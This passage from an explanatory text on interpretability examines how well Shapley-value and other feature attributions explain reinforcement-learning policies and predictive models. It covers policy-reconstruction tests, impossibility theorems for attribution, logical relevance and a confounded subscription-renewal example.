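Another test is to turn an explanation of a policy into a simple policy and measure how much reward that policy earns. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents one such method, now known as SILVER. It calculates the Shapley values of every feature in each visited state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then finds states about halfway between two clusters and fits them with a linear formula whose sign determines the action.

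SILVER was tested on policies from three common training algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. In CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, all three rebuilt policies earned the maximum reward of 500 over ten episodes. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the rebuilt PPO and A2C policies did better than the originals, and the rebuilt DQN policy did slightly worse. All three rebuilt policies varied less from one episode to the next than the originals.

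The DQN rule for MountainCar is easy to read and roughly amounts to pushing in the direction the car is already moving. The PPO and A2C rules are puzzling because the car's speed never exceeds 0.07 in the standard version of the task, and at such speeds the published formulas would always push right, which doesn't get the car up the hill. These formulas probably use rescaled inputs, but a reader would need to know the scale to understand them.

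High rewards for the rebuilt policy are weak evidence that SILVER divided the credit correctly. By the efficiency axiom, the shares in a state add up to the policy's action minus its average action. If the actions are 0 and 1, this sum is enough to identify which one the policy chose. Any other division with the same total would also identify it, so the rebuilt policy could earn high rewards even if the individual shares were wrong.

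SILVER also becomes less reliable with many actions, because one state can lie near several clusters. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, kept the boundary states but labeled each with the action the original policy takes there. This gave 36 training states in the game MsPacman, which has nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18. Agreement with the original policy did not predict reward well. One substitute policy in MsPacman chose the same action as the original in 82.9% of states but performed badly, while one in RoadRunner agreed in only 54.7% and slightly outperformed the original.

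Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states from *ReShap* in November. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes and trained simple substitute models on every state the policy visited and the action it took there. The table gives each substitute's return as a percentage of the original policy's. *ReShap* uses SHAP values only to describe the policy, so these returns don't test its attributions.

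| Environment and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

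The table omits A2C in the two Atari games, where the policy took the same action in every state, so any substitute could copy it. Linear regression does badly because it treats an action's number as a quantity. If actions 4 and 12 are both plausible, it may output action 8, which could be unrelated to either.

In LunarLander, where the policy fires engines to land a spacecraft, the decision tree agreed with the DQN policy in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%. Yet logistic regression earned almost twice the original's return, and the tree earned less than half. Agreement counts every state equally, although a mistake just above the ground can lower the return far more than one high up. A mistake can also take the craft into states that the original never visited, for which the substitute had no training examples. A substitute that earns almost twice the original's return is also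 clearly behaving differently from it.

Two policies can agree closely on both measures and still use different information. The triage system retrained without A makes the same decision as the original in 95% of cases and keeps 95% of its policy gain, but it relies on B, which the original ignores. An operator would have to test cases where A and B differ, or change one input at a time, to tell the two policies apart.

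To understand a rule, a person must also know what its inputs mean. LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. In the Atari games, however, a neural network first compresses the screen into 16 unlabeled numbers. A person can follow a tree that tests whether number 13 exceeds 0.81 and still not know what the policy is responding to.

### When an attribution is no better than guessing

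Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what attributions can show about how a model responds to a changed input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function and distribution. SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case.

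Suppose someone sees only a feature's share and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as that feature increases slightly. Someone who guesses by coin flip is right half the time in each case, so the two success rates add up to 1. By the theorem, no method of interpreting the share can guarantee a total above 1. The same limit applies to any two local behaviors.

The proof works because a share compares the case with a background that includes inputs far from it. Suppose a triage model has a single input, u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the case to explain has u = 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.6, one version of the model outputs 2 + 5(u − 0.5), which rises, and another outputs 2 − 5(u − 0.5), which falls. If both average 0.75 over the rest of the range, both have an overall average of 1. The share of u is then 2 − 1 = 1 in both versions, so it can't show whether the output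 rises or falls with u near the case. The general proof adjusts the model away from the case in the same way to produce any chosen share.

The theorem requires the set of possible models to be flexible enough to include such adjustments, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models. It also requires the background to include values outside the range that the question concerns. When features are correlated, conditional removal is not linear in the paper's sense, because it can give credit to an input that the formula does not use. The example still applies to conditional removal, however, because it has only one input and both removal rules give that input the same share.

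Because training might rarely produce the worst-case models, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the share gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, varied individual features by up to 10% of their range, and measured how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding features with little effect. Simpler methods based on the model's behavior near the case sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

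Part of the experimental result comes from how the researchers read the shares. They predicted that the output would rise if a feature's share exceeded a threshold. That rule fails even for the linear triage formula. When A is 0, its share of g is −2, yet changing A to 1 would raise g by 4. The share is negative because A is 0.5 below its average. Someone who knew the average could divide −2 by −0.5 to recover the coefficient of 4. The experiments are good evidence against using the sign alone, which the researchers note is common practice, but weaker evidence about what a more careful reader could learn from the same numbers. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it applies to any way of reading the share.

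Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. The analyst changes the feature, reruns the model and records the output, repeating this as needed. For the triage system, changing A from 0 to 1 when C is 0 raises g from −1.5 to 2.5 and changes the action. This test takes two runs and no background data. Testing many features at once is harder because the number of combinations grows quickly.

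### Credit for features the decision does not need

Marques-Silva and Huang object to Shapley values on logical grounds in *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024). They call a feature irrelevant to a model's decision if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of features that guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and that a relevant one can have a value of zero.

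The triage system has the first problem. When A is 1 and C is 0, A alone guarantees deferral, so C is irrelevant in this sense. Yet C's Shapley value for the probability of deferring is −0.125, because the average includes the case where A is not yet known. In that case, learning that no specialist is free (C = 0) lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.5.

The share of −0.125 is correct for a payoff based on average behavior, but that payoff was never meant to identify guarantees, so a nonzero share doesn't prove that the decision needed the feature. A better payoff for that purpose is 1 when a coalition guarantees the action and 0 otherwise. A then gets 1 and C gets 0. When A and C are both 1, each gets 1/2, because either would have been enough. However, checking for a guarantee means considering every possible value of the unknown features, including combinations that never occur, and this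 can be very slow for a large model.

### Why a correct attribution can give bad advice

An attribution can pass all of these tests and still mislead someone who wants to change an outcome. Dillon and colleagues show how with a subscription example in which they wrote the formula that determines whether customers renew, so they know what each change would do.

In an XGBoost model that predicted customer renewal, the discount, advertising and the number of bugs a customer reported had the highest SHAP scores. Customers who reported more bugs had higher predicted renewal rates, and customers with larger discounts had lower ones. A manager who took these patterns as advice would stop offering discounts, spend more on advertising and perhaps leave bugs unfixed.

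| Feature | Direction in the model, according to SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | positive | none (bugs themselves do slight harm) |
| Discount | negative | slightly positive |
| Advertising | positive | none |
| State of the economy | positive | positive |

The signs for reported bugs and discounts are reversed because both depend on how much a customer needs the product, which is not one of the model's inputs. Customers with greater need use the product more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. They also get smaller discounts, because the sales staff keep the large ones for customers who seem likely to leave. Need affects renewal much more strongly than either feature does. In the simulation's formula, one more unit of need directly raises the log-odds of renewal by 1.26, while going from no discount to the maximum of 50% raises them by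 only 0.175. SHAP gets the direction right for the economy because the economy is unrelated to need and to the other features.

The model can still forecast well. Customers who report bugs do renew more often, so a finance department could use the model's predictions to estimate next year's revenue. The predictions would become unreliable if the company changed how it gives discounts.

The error about advertising is easier to correct, because the data include both features that influence advertising, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which trains one model to predict advertising from such features and another to predict renewal from them. It then tests whether the unexplained part of advertising is related to the unexplained part of renewal. The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same adjustment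 isn't reliable for discounts, because the data don't include customers' need for the product. To find out whether discounts work, the company could offer them to randomly chosen customers and compare renewal rates.
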